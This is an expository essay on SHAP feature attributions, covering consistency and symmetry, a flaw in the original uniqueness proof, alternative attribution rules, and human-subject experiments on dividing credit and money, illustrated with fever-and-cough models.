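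The alphabetical method lacks symmetry, since it can give cough and fever different attributions even when their contributions are identical. If we also assume symmetry, consistency can rank two features in one model as well as compare two models. The proof uses a third model, Model C, which treats the two symptoms identically. It predicts a risk of 90 for both symptoms, 5 for either one alone, and 0 for neither. Its base value is 25, the same as Model B's, and its expected risk is 47.5 when one symptom is known to be present and the other is unknown.

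| | Added first | Added second |
|---|---|---|
| Fever in Model B | 20 | 40 |
| Either symptom in Model C | 22.5 | 42.5 |
| Cough in Model B | 25 | 45 |

By consistency, fever's attribution in Model B can't be higher than in Model C, and cough's can't be lower. By symmetry, fever and cough have equal attributions in Model C. So cough's attribution in Model B must be at least as high as fever's.

The same proof works for any two features $i$ and $j$ if $v(S \cup \{j\}) \ge v(S \cup \{i\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither. With ten features, the inequality has to hold for all 256 such coalitions. If it holds for some and fails for others, consistency and symmetry don't determine which feature ranks higher, and the ranking depends on the weights.

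Comparisons also need a common scale. A method that reported fever's attribution in points and cough's in tenths of a point could still be consistent, but nobody could compare the two numbers directly. Lundberg and colleagues note that SHAP values are all in the units of the model's output. The alphabetical method also uses a common scale, so a common scale can't replace symmetry.

Even without this argument, Model A is enough to show that Saabas and gain scores can't be trusted to compare features. Fever and cough play identical roles in the model, but the Saabas method gives them 20 and 40, and gain gives them 400 and 800.

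### Scores in current software

*Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) reports that the popular packages XGBoost, scikit-learn and gbm all used gain by default to score features over a dataset. XGBoost also used the Saabas method for single predictions.

XGBoost now includes SHAP values for trees, but it still offers the older scores. *Census income classification with XGBoost*, a tutorial in the current SHAP documentation, plots three of them for a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They are the default score in XGBoost's plotting function and two optional ones, gain and "cover", which is based on how many training cases reach a feature's splits. The tutorial notes that the three scores "all contradict each other" and recommends SHAP values because their consistency means that "they will order the features correctly".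 That claim is too strong, since consistency alone doesn't rank features within a model.

The tutorial ranks features by the average magnitude of their SHAP values across the dataset. This gives the expected result for Models A and B, where cough's average rises from 20 to 25 and fever's stays at 20. But consistency applies to signed attributions for a single input, not to averages of their magnitudes. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022), which Lundberg co-wrote, calls such averages "makeshift" because they come from methods designed to explain individual predictions. Sun adds that these averages can favour features with many distinct values, as gain and split count can.

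## Whether consistency singles out SHAP values

Lundberg and Lee criticized LIME and DeepLIFT based on their claim that only SHAP values combine local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They based this claim on Young's theorem in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*. But the theorem also assumes symmetry, and the claim is false without that assumption.

### Young's theorem and its proof

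Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic rule for dividing the value of every possible game among a fixed set of players. Shapley's own characterization used linearity and the dummy property, and Young replaced both with strong monotonicity.

The uniqueness proof needs only one consequence of consistency, that a player's share depends solely on that player's own marginal contributions. Game theorists call this marginality, and *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) reports that Young emphasized it is enough. So the Shapley value's uniqueness doesn't depend on the intuitive part of consistency, that a larger contribution should never receive less credit.

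Young's argument breaks a game into simple pieces called unanimity games. For a group of players $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ is worth 1 to every coalition that includes all of $T$, and 0 to every other coalition. Any game is a sum of these pieces,

$$v = \sum_{T} c_T\,u_T,$$

where the coefficient $c_T$ is the value of $T$ minus the coefficients of all the smaller groups inside it. After subtracting the base values, and writing F for fever and C for cough, Models A and B are

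$$v_A = 20u_F + 20u_C + 20u_{FC}, \qquad v_B = 20u_F + 25u_C + 20u_{FC}.$$

In both models, knowing about both symptoms adds 20 points beyond what each adds on its own. The proof then works upwards from games with few terms to games with many:

1. If a game has no terms, every coalition is worth zero. All players contribute the same, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency those shares are zero.
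2. In a longer game, take a player who is missing from at least one term, and delete the terms without that player. The player's marginal contributions stay the same, because joining a coalition can never complete a group to which the player doesn't belong. By marginality, the player's share also stays the same, and the earlier steps have already settled the share in the shorter game.
3. Any players still left belong to every term, so they are interchangeable. By symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency those shares add up to whatever the others have not received.

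Each step leaves only one possible answer. Since the Shapley value has all three properties, it must be that answer.

In Model B, fever is missing from the term $25u_C$. Deleting that term leaves $20u_F + 20u_{FC}$, a game worth 40 points. To find cough's share of this game, we also delete $20u_F$, which leaves $20u_{FC}$, the 20 points that arise from the combination of symptoms. Symmetry, used only in this step, splits them equally, so cough gets 10 of the 40 points and fever gets 30. Fever's share in Model B is also 30, which leaves 35 of the 65 points for cough.

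Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, gives a different proof, which changes the game until all the players are alike, keeping one player's contributions fixed at each step. One step turns Model B into Model A. Fever contributes 20 points when added first and 40 when added second in Model B, and both symptoms contribute these amounts in Model A. Symmetry and efficiency give each symptom 30 points in Model A, so by marginality fever also gets 30 in Model B.

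Both proofs find the attributions for one model using other models. For Model B on its own, the three properties rule out very little. The Saabas method's attributions, 25 points for cough and 40 for fever, add up to the right total. Symmetry doesn't apply because the two symptoms contribute different amounts, and consistency doesn't apply because it compares two models. The theorem therefore restricts a method applied to many models, rather than a single explanation. The method doesn't have to cover every possible game, though. Pintér shows that the theorem also holds within several narrower classes, such as games in which adding a player never lowers the value.

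### The mistake about symmetry

Lundberg and Lee stated that the third axiom in Young's theorem was redundant in their setting. Sundararajan and Najmi disproved this with a model that multiplies three features together. All three features equal 1 in the input being explained, while in the background data each is independently 1 with a tiny probability and otherwise 0. The expected output stays close to 0 until all three features are known, when it jumps to 1. Whichever feature becomes known last gets the credit, so averaging over all orders gives each feature a SHAP value of about 1/3.

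A method that always adds the features in the order $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$, much like the alphabetical method in the previous section, gives them 0, 0 and 1. It still has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties. Local accuracy holds because each contribution starts from the value where the previous one ended. Consistency holds because the order never changes. Missingness is irrelevant because the input has all its features.

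Van Batenburg gives an even smaller counterexample. The value function of a two-feature model is 0 when neither feature is known, 1 when only one is, and 3 when both are. The rule removes the features in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop. Removing the first feature lowers the value from 3 to 1, so that feature gets 2. Removing the second lowers it from 1 to 0, so it gets 1. Each feature's Shapley value is 1.5.

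Van Batenburg traces the mistake to a step just before Equation 9 in the proof, where Lundberg and Lee swap two features, $i$ and $j$. Consistency alone doesn't relate the attributions of two different features, so the swap already requires symmetry. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a comment written with Lundberg's help on the 2017 paper, places the mistake at the same step. It calls the hidden assumption "anonymity", meaning that the names of the features can't affect the explanation. Anonymity is stronger than symmetry, the property the proof was meant to show.

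Van Batenburg's corrected theorem uses the repaired form of consistency and adds symmetry, likewise limited to features present in the explained input. Without this limit, symmetry would conflict with missingness. Suppose the input has feature 1 but lacks feature 2, and the value function is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone, and 2 with both. Missingness gives feature 2 an attribution of zero, so symmetry would give feature 1 zero too, but local accuracy requires feature 1 to get 1. The corrected formula also counts only the present features in calculating the weights. For data with no missing values, the result is Young's theorem.

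The mistake also weakens the original argument that DeepLIFT must be inconsistent. Under the corrected theorem, DeepLIFT might only be asymmetric, and an example shows that it is. Suppose a network unit adds 20 points for a fever and 10 for a cough, subtracts 20, and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. Compared with a healthy patient, each symptom contributes 0 when added first and 10 when added second, so symmetry requires equal credit. DeepLIFT's basic rule gives fever 6.7 and cough 3.3. The example in the previous section proves that DeepLIFT is also inconsistent.

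Papers still repeat the original claim. Sarpong and Commey list it as an established result, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) credits it to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Pollard and Wray repeat it in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), a study of how AI models answer questions about videos. They also cite Shapley's four original properties, which do single out the Shapley value, so their method still has a sound justification.

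### Other consistent rules

Cough's Saabas value falls from Model A to Model B because the order in which the method adds features changes with the tree. Using a single order does not in itself violate consistency. If fever is always added first, cough gets 40 points in Model A and 45 in Model B, as consistency requires.

Any fixed weighting of the orders is also consistent. Give each order $\pi$ a weight $w(\pi)$ that isn't negative, with all the weights adding up to 1, and define

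$$\phi_i^{w} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr].$$

Local accuracy and consistency hold for each order separately, so they hold for the weighted average too. Game theorists call such averages random-order values. SHAP is the case where every order has weight $1/d!$.

Not every rule with Lundberg and Lee's properties is a random-order value, which answers a question raised in the comment on SHAP's uniqueness. Suppose a method calculates SHAP values for fever and cough and then moves 7 points from cough to fever in every explanation. The total stays the same, so local accuracy holds, and the 7 points cancel out when two models are compared, so consistency holds too. But fever would get 7 points even from a model that ignores both symptoms, which no random-order value allows. Local accuracy and consistency therefore don't guarantee the dummy property. Young's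 theorem excludes this method because fever and cough contribute identically to that model but would get 7 and −7.

Many rules outside this family have little merit, but a random-order value can be a sensible choice. The comment gives the example of a doctor who examines a patient's arm before ordering an X-ray. The doctor learns a lot from the examination when it comes first, but perhaps nothing once the X-ray is available. SHAP gives both orders equal weight, although the second rarely happens.

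In another of the comment's examples, an analyst estimates a health worker's risk of COVID-19 at 10% before seeing any evidence and at 98% after learning that the worker has no cough, a fever and a positive swab test. The fever's SHAP value is 7.2 percentage points. If the swab result is always added last, the fever's contribution is 10 percentage points.

A weighted Shapley value divides each unanimity game among its members in fixed proportions instead of equally. If fever has three times the weight of cough, it gets 15 of the 20 points from the combination of symptoms. In Model A, fever gets 35 points and cough gets 25. In Model B, fever still gets 35, and cough gets 30. The weighted value satisfies consistency, but it ranks fever above cough in Model B even though cough contributes more to every coalition. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) gives up symmetry so that some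 players can have priority over others.

The Banzhaf value keeps symmetry and gives up local accuracy. It averages a feature's marginal contributions with the same weight for every coalition:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The weights are fixed and positive, so the Banzhaf value is consistent for the same reason as the Shapley value. The two values are identical when there are only two features. In the product of three features, each feature contributes about 1 to one of the four coalitions of the others and about 0 to the rest. Its Banzhaf value is therefore about 1/4, and the three attributions add up to about 3/4 instead of 1. The total can also be too high. If the output is 1 when at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise, each feature gets 1/2, for a total of 1.5.

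Correcting the total of the Banzhaf values can break consistency. Suppose the model that multiplies three features also takes a fourth feature that it ignores. The Banzhaf values still add up to 3/4. Dividing the missing 1/4 equally among the four features would give the fourth feature 1/16, but the same feature would get 0 in a model that always outputs 0. Its contributions are zero in both models, so a consistent method can't give it different attributions.

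*Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which random-order values keep efficiency and semivalues, a family that includes the Banzhaf value, keep symmetry. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) cites a related theorem by Weber that a rule averaging each player's marginal contributions using fixed probabilities is efficient only if it is a random-order value.

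The table compares four rules, including the equal split of the total from an earlier section. Each of the last three lacks exactly one of Young's properties, so none of the properties follows from the other two.

| Rule | Local accuracy | Symmetry | Consistency | Product of three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Fixed order | Yes | No | Yes | 0, 0, 1 |
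| Banzhaf value | No | Yes | Yes | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Equal split | Yes | Yes | No | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

### Whether to require symmetry

Defenders of SHAP can reply that symmetry is a small assumption to add. Even Sundararajan and Najmi, who pointed out the mistake, call symmetry "a natural requirement with obvious justification". If two features have the same effect on the value function, someone who knows nothing else about them has no reason to credit one more than the other. The corrected theorem also still doesn't assume linearity or the dummy property, and avoiding those assumptions was the appeal of Young's approach.

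The effect of requiring symmetry depends on the model. In a linear model with the marginal value function, a feature contributes the same amount in every order, so all random-order values agree. In the product of three features, the whole prediction comes from their combination, and a random-order value can divide it among them in any proportions unless symmetry is required, which makes the shares equal.

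In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) argue that symmetry is sometimes wrong because it ignores cause and effect. Suppose one feature completely determines another, so that both carry the same information about the prediction. Symmetry requires equal attributions, but a user might reasonably want to credit only the cause. The paper therefore uses random-order values that put known causes before their effects. Someone more interested in immediate causes can reverse the order. Without any causal knowledge, all orders get equal weight, which gives the ordinary Shapley value.

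They tested this on a neural network that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, including education and marital status, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orders. They then averaged the attributions over the dataset to measure each feature's contribution to the model's accuracy. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the accuracy. According to Frye and colleagues, this is because sex helps to predict later features such as occupation and hours worked.

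The larger figure is useful for investigating how differences between men and women end up in the predictions. It is less useful to a developer who wants to know how the model uses the column for sex, since it includes credit for information that the model could be getting from other columns. Both sets of attributions are consistent, so the choice between them depends on what the user wants to know.

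Another objection to carrying symmetry over from game theory is practical. The comment on SHAP's uniqueness points out that a company can subtract the cost of recruiting a team member from the team's earnings, after which the order of recruitment hardly matters. But nobody can subtract the price of an X-ray from the probability of a fracture. Doctors often collect information in an order that reflects such costs, and symmetry ignores that order. For debugging a model, however, equal weights are a reasonable default, according to the comment.

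### The choice of value function

Even with symmetry, Young's theorem only determines how to divide the value of a given game, and the game for a prediction depends on the value function. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge this by claiming uniqueness only for a given way of filling in absent features.

Take again the population in which half of all patients have both symptoms and the other half have neither. For a patient with both, the three common value functions give these Shapley values:

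| Value function | Fever in A | Fever in B | Cough in A | Cough in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 20 | 22.5 | 20 | 22.5 |
| Marginal | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Baseline (healthy patient) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

Every row satisfies consistency, local accuracy and symmetry, but the rows differ in whether fever's attribution changes when the model adds 10 points for a cough. With the conditional value function, one of fever's contributions rises, because knowing about the fever also reveals the cough. With the other two, fever's contributions stay the same. Consistency can't determine which result is right, because it applies only after the value function has fixed the contributions. Shapley values would be consistent even if the software filled in absent features with nonsense values, as long as it used the same values for both models.

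Young's theorem determines the division once the value function is fixed, so Sundararajan and Najmi are too harsh when they conclude that the variety of Shapley values makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". Their criticism is fair, though, when someone uses the theorem to recommend one particular piece of SHAP software.

Symmetry can also mean different things for the model and for the value function. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. If the first is 2 with probability $p$ and the second is 2 with probability $q$, the attributions for an input with two 2s are $1-p$ and $1-q$. The model treats the features identically, so Sundararajan and Najmi count the unequal attributions as a failure of symmetry. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) replies that the result makes sense, because the rarer value is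 further from its average and so accounts for more of the difference from the average prediction. It adds that symmetry still holds for the value function, which is the only symmetry Young's theorem requires.

To avoid such ambiguities, Sundararajan and Najmi state their properties in terms of the model itself. They prove that Shapley values with a baseline value function are the only attributions that satisfy all of these properties, which include linearity, symmetry, the dummy property and demand monotonicity. Another property is that changing a feature's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves its attribution unchanged.

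A similar list singles out integrated gradients instead. This method follows a straight line from the reference case to the explained input and adds up each feature's effect along the way. The main change to the list is that proportionality replaces demand monotonicity. If the model depends only on the sum of its features and the reference values are all zero, proportionality requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value. For the model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ with $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 1$, integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

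Integrated gradients isn't consistent in Lundberg and Lee's sense, because it depends on outputs that the baseline value function leaves out. The models $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ have the same value function when both features are 1 in the explained input and 0 in the reference case. Consistency therefore requires the same attributions for both models, and the Shapley values are 1/2 for each feature. Integrated gradients gives 1/2 each for the first model but 2/3 and 1/3 for the second, where the output is more sensitive to $x_1$. Someone who thinks the explanation should reflect this difference in sensitivity has a reason to reject consistency, at least with a baseline value function.

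## Whether people expect importance to behave this way

Young's theorem shows which rules are consistent, but it can't show that consistency is worth having. For that, SHAP's developers appeal mainly to intuition. Their argument has four steps:

1. A feature's importance should reflect how much the model relies on it.
2. If a model changes so that it relies more on a feature, the feature's importance should therefore not fall.
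3. Consistency expresses this idea formally.
4. So consistent attributions behave as people expect.

Lundberg and Lee predicted that people's explanations would agree with SHAP more than with methods that lack one of its three properties. Their test assumed that a good explanation of a model should match the explanations of people who understand the model.

Step 3 relies on more than the informal idea of consistency, which is about a feature that becomes more important. The formal property also covers a feature whose contributions stay the same while another feature's change. From Model A to Model B, the gap between the prediction and the base value grows from 60 to 65 points, and consistency requires that fever get none of the extra 5. Someone who thinks of the two symptoms as working together might disagree.

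### How people explain simple models

Lundberg and Lee ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, 30 people explained a sickness score of 2 for a patient with both a fever and a cough. The score would be 5 with only one of the symptoms and 0 with neither. Each symptom raises the score by 5 if it is added first and lowers it by 3 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.

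In the second study, 52 people read a story about three men whose joint earnings depended on their best score. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so together they earned $5. The first man adds $5 if he comes before the second and $1 if he comes after, which averages to $3. The second man adds $4 if he comes before the first and nothing if he comes after, which averages to $2, and the third never adds anything.

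Lundberg and Lee report that people's explanations agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME or DeepLIFT. They show only the most common answer in each study, so it is unclear how many participants gave it.

The sickness score can't test consistency because the two symptoms play identical roles. Any symmetric method whose attributions add up to the right total gives each symptom 1 point. LIME also treats the symptoms alike, apart from sampling noise, so its attributions could differ from these only if their total were wrong.

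The story about the three men is more informative, because an equal split would give each man $1.67. But people could arrive at $3, $2 and $0 without using the Shapley formula's logic. Dividing the $5 in proportion to the men's scores gives $2.78, $2.22 and $0, which rounds to the same whole dollars. Proportional division isn't consistent, because if we divide the points in Models A and B in proportion to what each symptom adds on its own, fever's share falls from 30 to 28.9 even though its contributions are the same in both models.

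For their 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people the tree for Model A. They explained that a fever and a cough had raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and asked how much of the 60-point rise they would credit to each symptom. Participants could enter any numbers, and the researchers did not select them for expertise in machine learning. The most common answer credited the two symptoms equally. Fewer people gave more credit to fever, the first split in the tree, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does.

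This result is evidence against the Saabas method, but it doesn't support SHAP over other symmetric methods whose attributions add up to the right total. Participants could also have halved the 60 points without thinking about the model.

*Explainable AI for Trees* reports a larger study, in which 33 people each explained four models, with three cases per model. Each model was a sickness score based on fever and cough. Participants also saw a headache feature, which none of the models used. One model added 2 points for fever and 2 for cough. Another did the same but added 6 more points if the patient had both. The remaining two followed the logical rules "or" and "exclusive or". In all twelve cases, the most common answer matched the Shapley values almost perfectly, while the Saabas method differed from that answer in several.

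This study comes closest to a test of consistency, because the same people explained more than one model. For a patient with all three symptoms, a fever always contributes 2 points in the first model. In the second, it contributes 2 points if it comes before the cough and 8 if it comes after, so consistency requires that fever's share not fall. Its Shapley value rises from 2 to 5, and the most common answer rose in nearly the same way.

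But the patient's score also rises, from 4 to 10, so even someone who always splits the score equally between the two symptoms would give fever more credit in the second model. A better test would change only one symptom's contributions, as in the step from Model A to Model B. Fever and cough are interchangeable in all four of the study's models, so no pair of them can provide that test.

The study's cases also left out some of SHAP's stranger results. The researchers compared each patient with a healthy population, so a symptom the patient lacked got no credit. In Model A, where half of all patients have a cough, the absence of a cough can get a credit of −30. Participants in the four studies never had to explain a case like that.

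Agreement between SHAP values and people's judgments is harder to interpret when people can't see how the model works. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) compared SHAP values for real alerts with the contributions people assigned to the same features. Agreement varied across alerts, and the paper counts a rank correlation above 0.20 as strong.

Low agreement might mean that SHAP divides the credit oddly, or that the model uses features people wouldn't. High agreement can also be misleading. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns of confirmation bias, in which people accept an explanation because it highlights the features they would have used, even if the model used something else. The studies with simple models largely avoid this problem because participants knew the models' rules.

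### How people divide money

Experiments on sharing money test the properties behind SHAP in more detail. *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2022) reports experiments in which impartial observers divided money among three recipients, given what each pair and the whole group could earn. The working-paper version (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020) includes a problem about three musicians who could earn $900 as a trio. The first and second could earn $800 as a duo, the first and third $600, and the second and third $400. None could earn anything alone.

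The musicians' Shapley values are $400, $300 and $200. On average, participants gave them $374, $296 and $231, which lies between the Shapley values and an equal split of $300 each.

The experiment had three versions, with 286 observers in all. In the first, the recipients earned baskets of imaginary objects in a quiz, and a group's value depended on how well its members' objects matched. In the second, the recipients got the same baskets at random. The third used the musicians, with the same games but ten times as much money. The researchers dropped 12 people who split the money unequally in a game where all three recipients were interchangeable, which left 274.

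De Clippel and Rozen found that a simple mix described the average answers well:

$$\text{payment}_i = \delta \times \text{Shapley value}_i + (1-\delta) \times \text{equal share}.$$

The weight $\delta$ on the Shapley value was 0.37 in the first two versions and 0.61 in the third. Average answers satisfied symmetry and mostly satisfied linearity, which the paper calls additivity. They clearly violated the dummy property, because participants gave money to a recipient who added nothing to any group.

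De Clippel and Rozen also found support for coalitional monotonicity, which they call monotonicity and which is weaker than Young's condition. The average answers across two of their games violated Young's condition. In one game, the first two recipients can earn $60 together and the third adds nothing to any group. In the other, the first two can earn only $30 together, and the third can earn $15 with either of them but adds nothing once both are present.

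The third recipient contributes at least as much to every group in the second game as in the first. Strong monotonicity therefore requires that the payment not be lower there, and the Shapley value rises from $0 to $5. Participants' average payment fell in all three versions:

| | Quiz | Random baskets | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Shapley value | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Participants closest to the Shapley value | 5% | 11% | 20% |
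| Participants closest to an equal split | 38% | 51% | 20% |
| Third recipient's average payment, first game | $11.34 | $13.00 | $95.44 |
| Third recipient's average payment, second game | $8.41 | $8.18 | $68.93 |

The violation appears in individual participants' choices, not just in the averages. At least 85 of the 274 participants split the money exactly equally in both games. Because the total in the second game was half that in the first, they gave the third recipient half as much.

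### Which properties people follow

Nobody can earn anything alone in de Clippel and Rozen's games, but in most models a single feature can change the output by itself. In Model A, for example, each symptom adds 20 points on its own. *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* (d'Eon and Larson, 2020) covers games in which single players can also earn something. Participants recruited on Mechanical Turk divided 60 pieces of gold among three characters who had played a video game together. After the researchers removed careless answers, 75 people remained in the first experiment, which had 11 games, and 74 in the second, which had 17.

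In each game, at least 25 of the 75 people in the first experiment chose an equal split. What each character could earn alone strongly influenced the others. In one game, the characters could earn 40, 10 and 10 pieces alone, and any pair could earn 60. The Shapley values are 30, 15 and 15, but 14 people gave rewards close to 40, 10 and 10.

For the second experiment, d'Eon and Larson designed games in which the solo earnings were misleading. In one of them, the first character could earn 20 pieces alone and the other two only 5 each. The second character made up the difference by adding more to larger groups, so the first two both had a Shapley value of 25. Most answers still favoured the first character. In four other games, nobody chose the Shapley values.

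Giving extra weight to solo earnings is inconsistent only if the rule must also be symmetric and produce the right total. Participants could submit an answer only after handing out all the gold, so the total was always right. The table shows how often they followed five other properties.

| Property | Requirement | How often participants followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Players with identical contributions get the same reward | 86.7% |
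| Null player (the dummy property) | A player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing | 11% |
| Additivity | If one game is the sum of two others, so are its rewards | 58.1% |
| Local monotonicity | A player who contributes at least as much as another to every group gets at least as much | 89.0% and 95.6% |
| Coalitional monotonicity | If one group becomes worth more, none of its members gets less | 97.3% and 77.3% |

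The two figures for local monotonicity come from the two experiments. The two for coalitional monotonicity come from two pairs of games in the first experiment. To test additivity, d'Eon and Larson used games that differed only in that every character could earn the same extra amount alone. The full group still earned 60 pieces of gold, so additivity and symmetry required the rewards to stay the same. Most of the comparisons that passed came from people who always split the gold equally.

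The result for null players is direct evidence against strong monotonicity. That property requires a null player to get the same reward as in a game where no group earns anything, so the reward must be zero. About nine out of ten answers gave the null player something, which violates the property. D'Eon and Larson also conclude that their participants can't have been following it.

The high rates for the two weaker forms of monotonicity look more encouraging for SHAP, because any consistent and symmetric method satisfies both forms.

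However, an equal split satisfies both properties in these games whatever the players contribute, because the total was always 60 pieces. In each game of the first experiment, at least a third of people split equally, so the rates overstate how many were paying attention to contributions.

### What a mixed rule does to consistency

By Young's theorem, any symmetric rule that divides the whole total must break strong monotonicity unless it is the Shapley value. The mixes that de Clippel and Rozen found are therefore inconsistent whenever they give the equal split any weight. Models A and B show how this happens with a half-and-half mix:

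| Rule | Fever in A | Fever in B | Cough in A | Cough in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Equal split | 30 | 32.5 | 30 | 32.5 |
| Half-and-half mix | 30 | 31.25 | 30 | 33.75 |

Fever's contributions are the same in both models, but the mix gives it 1.25 more points in Model B. The total is 5 points larger in that model, and the mix splits half of the increase equally between the symptoms.

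The mix still gives cough more credit when cough contributes more, so it fits the informal idea in step 2 of the intuition argument. It also satisfies weak monotonicity, which requires that a player's share not fall if neither the player's contribution to any group nor the total falls. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* describes a theorem by Casajus and Huettner that, in three-player games like those in the experiments, the symmetric and efficient rules satisfying this condition are exactly the mixes of the Shapley value and an equal split.

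The intuition argument is therefore incomplete. Someone who believes that greater reliance should never lower a feature's importance may be thinking of a case where the total doesn't shrink. Weak monotonicity captures that belief, and many rules besides SHAP satisfy it. Accepting consistency also requires believing that the total shouldn't matter, but the experiments suggest that many people take the total into account when they divide money.

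Weak monotonicity may not describe people's judgments in general, though. D'Eon and Larson found that mixes of the Shapley value and an equal split fit their data poorly. They also tried a broader family of rules that can treat solo and pair earnings differently. Even with a total error of 10 pieces of gold allowed per game, these rules described only 40% of participants, most of whom had split equally every time.

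### Pay and explanation

Defenders of SHAP can object that people have reasons to be generous to other people that don't apply to symptoms. A musician who adds nothing to a trio might still deserve some money for turning up, but giving credit to a headache that the model ignores would be a mistake about the model. Participants seem to recognize this difference. In the study of four sickness scores, the most common answers gave the unused headache feature essentially nothing, whereas only 11% of the answers in d'Eon and Larson's study gave nothing to a null player. The comparison is rough because one result is the most common answer and the other is a rate, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

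The setting affects people's answers even when the question is always about money. De Clippel and Rozen's participants gave much more weight to the Shapley value when the recipients were musicians than when they held baskets of imaginary objects. One of d'Eon and Larson's participants remarked that people who play video games together usually share their winnings equally, whatever each contributed. D'Eon and Larson suggest that a merger between companies might lead to more calculated answers.

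But SHAP's defenders can't dismiss judgments about pay altogether, because Lundberg and Lee's story about the three men is about dividing money. Of their two 2017 studies, only the one using this story had Shapley values that differed from an equal split.

Some of the behaviour in the pay experiments probably has little to do with generosity. Favouring whoever earns the most alone may be a shortcut that avoids working through every group. The same shortcut would affect how people explain models, where the calculation is just as hard. Someone who judges a symptom by what it does alone will disagree with SHAP whenever combinations of symptoms matter in different ways. The pay experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether an unused feature deserves credit, but better evidence about how people handle interactions.

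Consistency could still be a good standard even if it conflicted with people's intuitions. Hospitals that compare explanations before and after a model update have a use for it regardless of how untrained people would answer, but Lundberg and Lee set out to test a different argument.

A direct test would show people Models A and B side by side and ask how each symptom's share should change. The rules differ on fever. Its share stays the same under SHAP, rises under an equal split, and falls if people divide the points in proportion to what each symptom adds alone. The researchers would have to tell participants that the average risk also rises. Otherwise, participants might compare the patient with a healthy person, which would give them more points to divide in both models.

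## When a model relies more on a feature and its SHAP value still falls

A lender who says that a new credit model relies more on income usually means that the output now changes more when an applicant's income rises and nothing else changes. The consistency property instead compares marginal contributions, which depend on the model, the explained input, the background data and the way absent features are filled in. A feature's SHAP value can therefore fall without violating consistency, even if the model has become more sensitive to that feature at every possible input.

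### A steeper slope and a smaller attribution

Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two independent features. Feature $x$ is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and $y$ is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The old model outputs $\sqrt{x} + y$ and the new one outputs $x + y$. Between $x = 1$ and $x = 3$, the slope of $\sqrt{x}$ is at most 1/2 and the slope of $x$ is 1, so the new model is at least twice as sensitive to $x$. Yet for the input $x = 2$, $y = 2$, the SHAP value of $x$ falls from 0.032 to 0.

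Both models add a separate term for each feature, so $x$ contributes the same amount whether it comes before or after $y$. That amount is its own term minus the term's average:

$$\sqrt{2} - \frac{1 + \sqrt{2} + \sqrt{3}}{3} \approx 0.032, \qquad 2 - \frac{1 + 2 + 3}{3} = 0.$$

The new model raises the term for $x = 2$ by 0.586, but it raises the average by 0.618, so both of $x$'s contributions fall by 0.032. The coalition condition would rule out a lower attribution only if neither contribution fell. Since both fell, the condition holds in the opposite direction, and consistency implies that the attribution cannot rise.

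The other two values of $x$ behave as one would expect:

| Value of $x$ | SHAP value in $\sqrt{x} + y$ | SHAP value in $x + y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.382 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.350 | 1 |

A value of 2 is slightly above average on the square-root scale and exactly average on the ordinary one. An attribution of zero therefore correctly describes how $x$ contributes to this prediction's difference from the average, but it doesn't measure how much the model uses $x$. If the model became steeper still and output $x^2 + y$, the attribution at $x = 2$ would drop to −0.67, so the feature would have gone from raising the prediction to lowering it even as the model relied on it more.

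The SHAP value of $x$ falls because it averages contributions with opposite signs, and the negative one grows more than the positive one. When the input is compared with a background case where $x = 1$, the contribution of $x$ grows from 0.414 to 1. Against a case with $x = 3$, it goes from −0.318 to −1, and against a case with $x = 2$ it stays at 0. The contribution doesn't shrink in size in any of these comparisons, but 1 and −1 cancel in the average.

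### Signs and magnitudes

In a linear model with the marginal value function, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. If the value is 1 and the mean is 3, doubling the coefficient from 1 to 2 moves the SHAP value from −2 to −4. The SHAP value falls, as it did for the patient without a cough in Model B, but its magnitude doubles. Anyone who reads SHAP values as measures of reliance is using their magnitudes.

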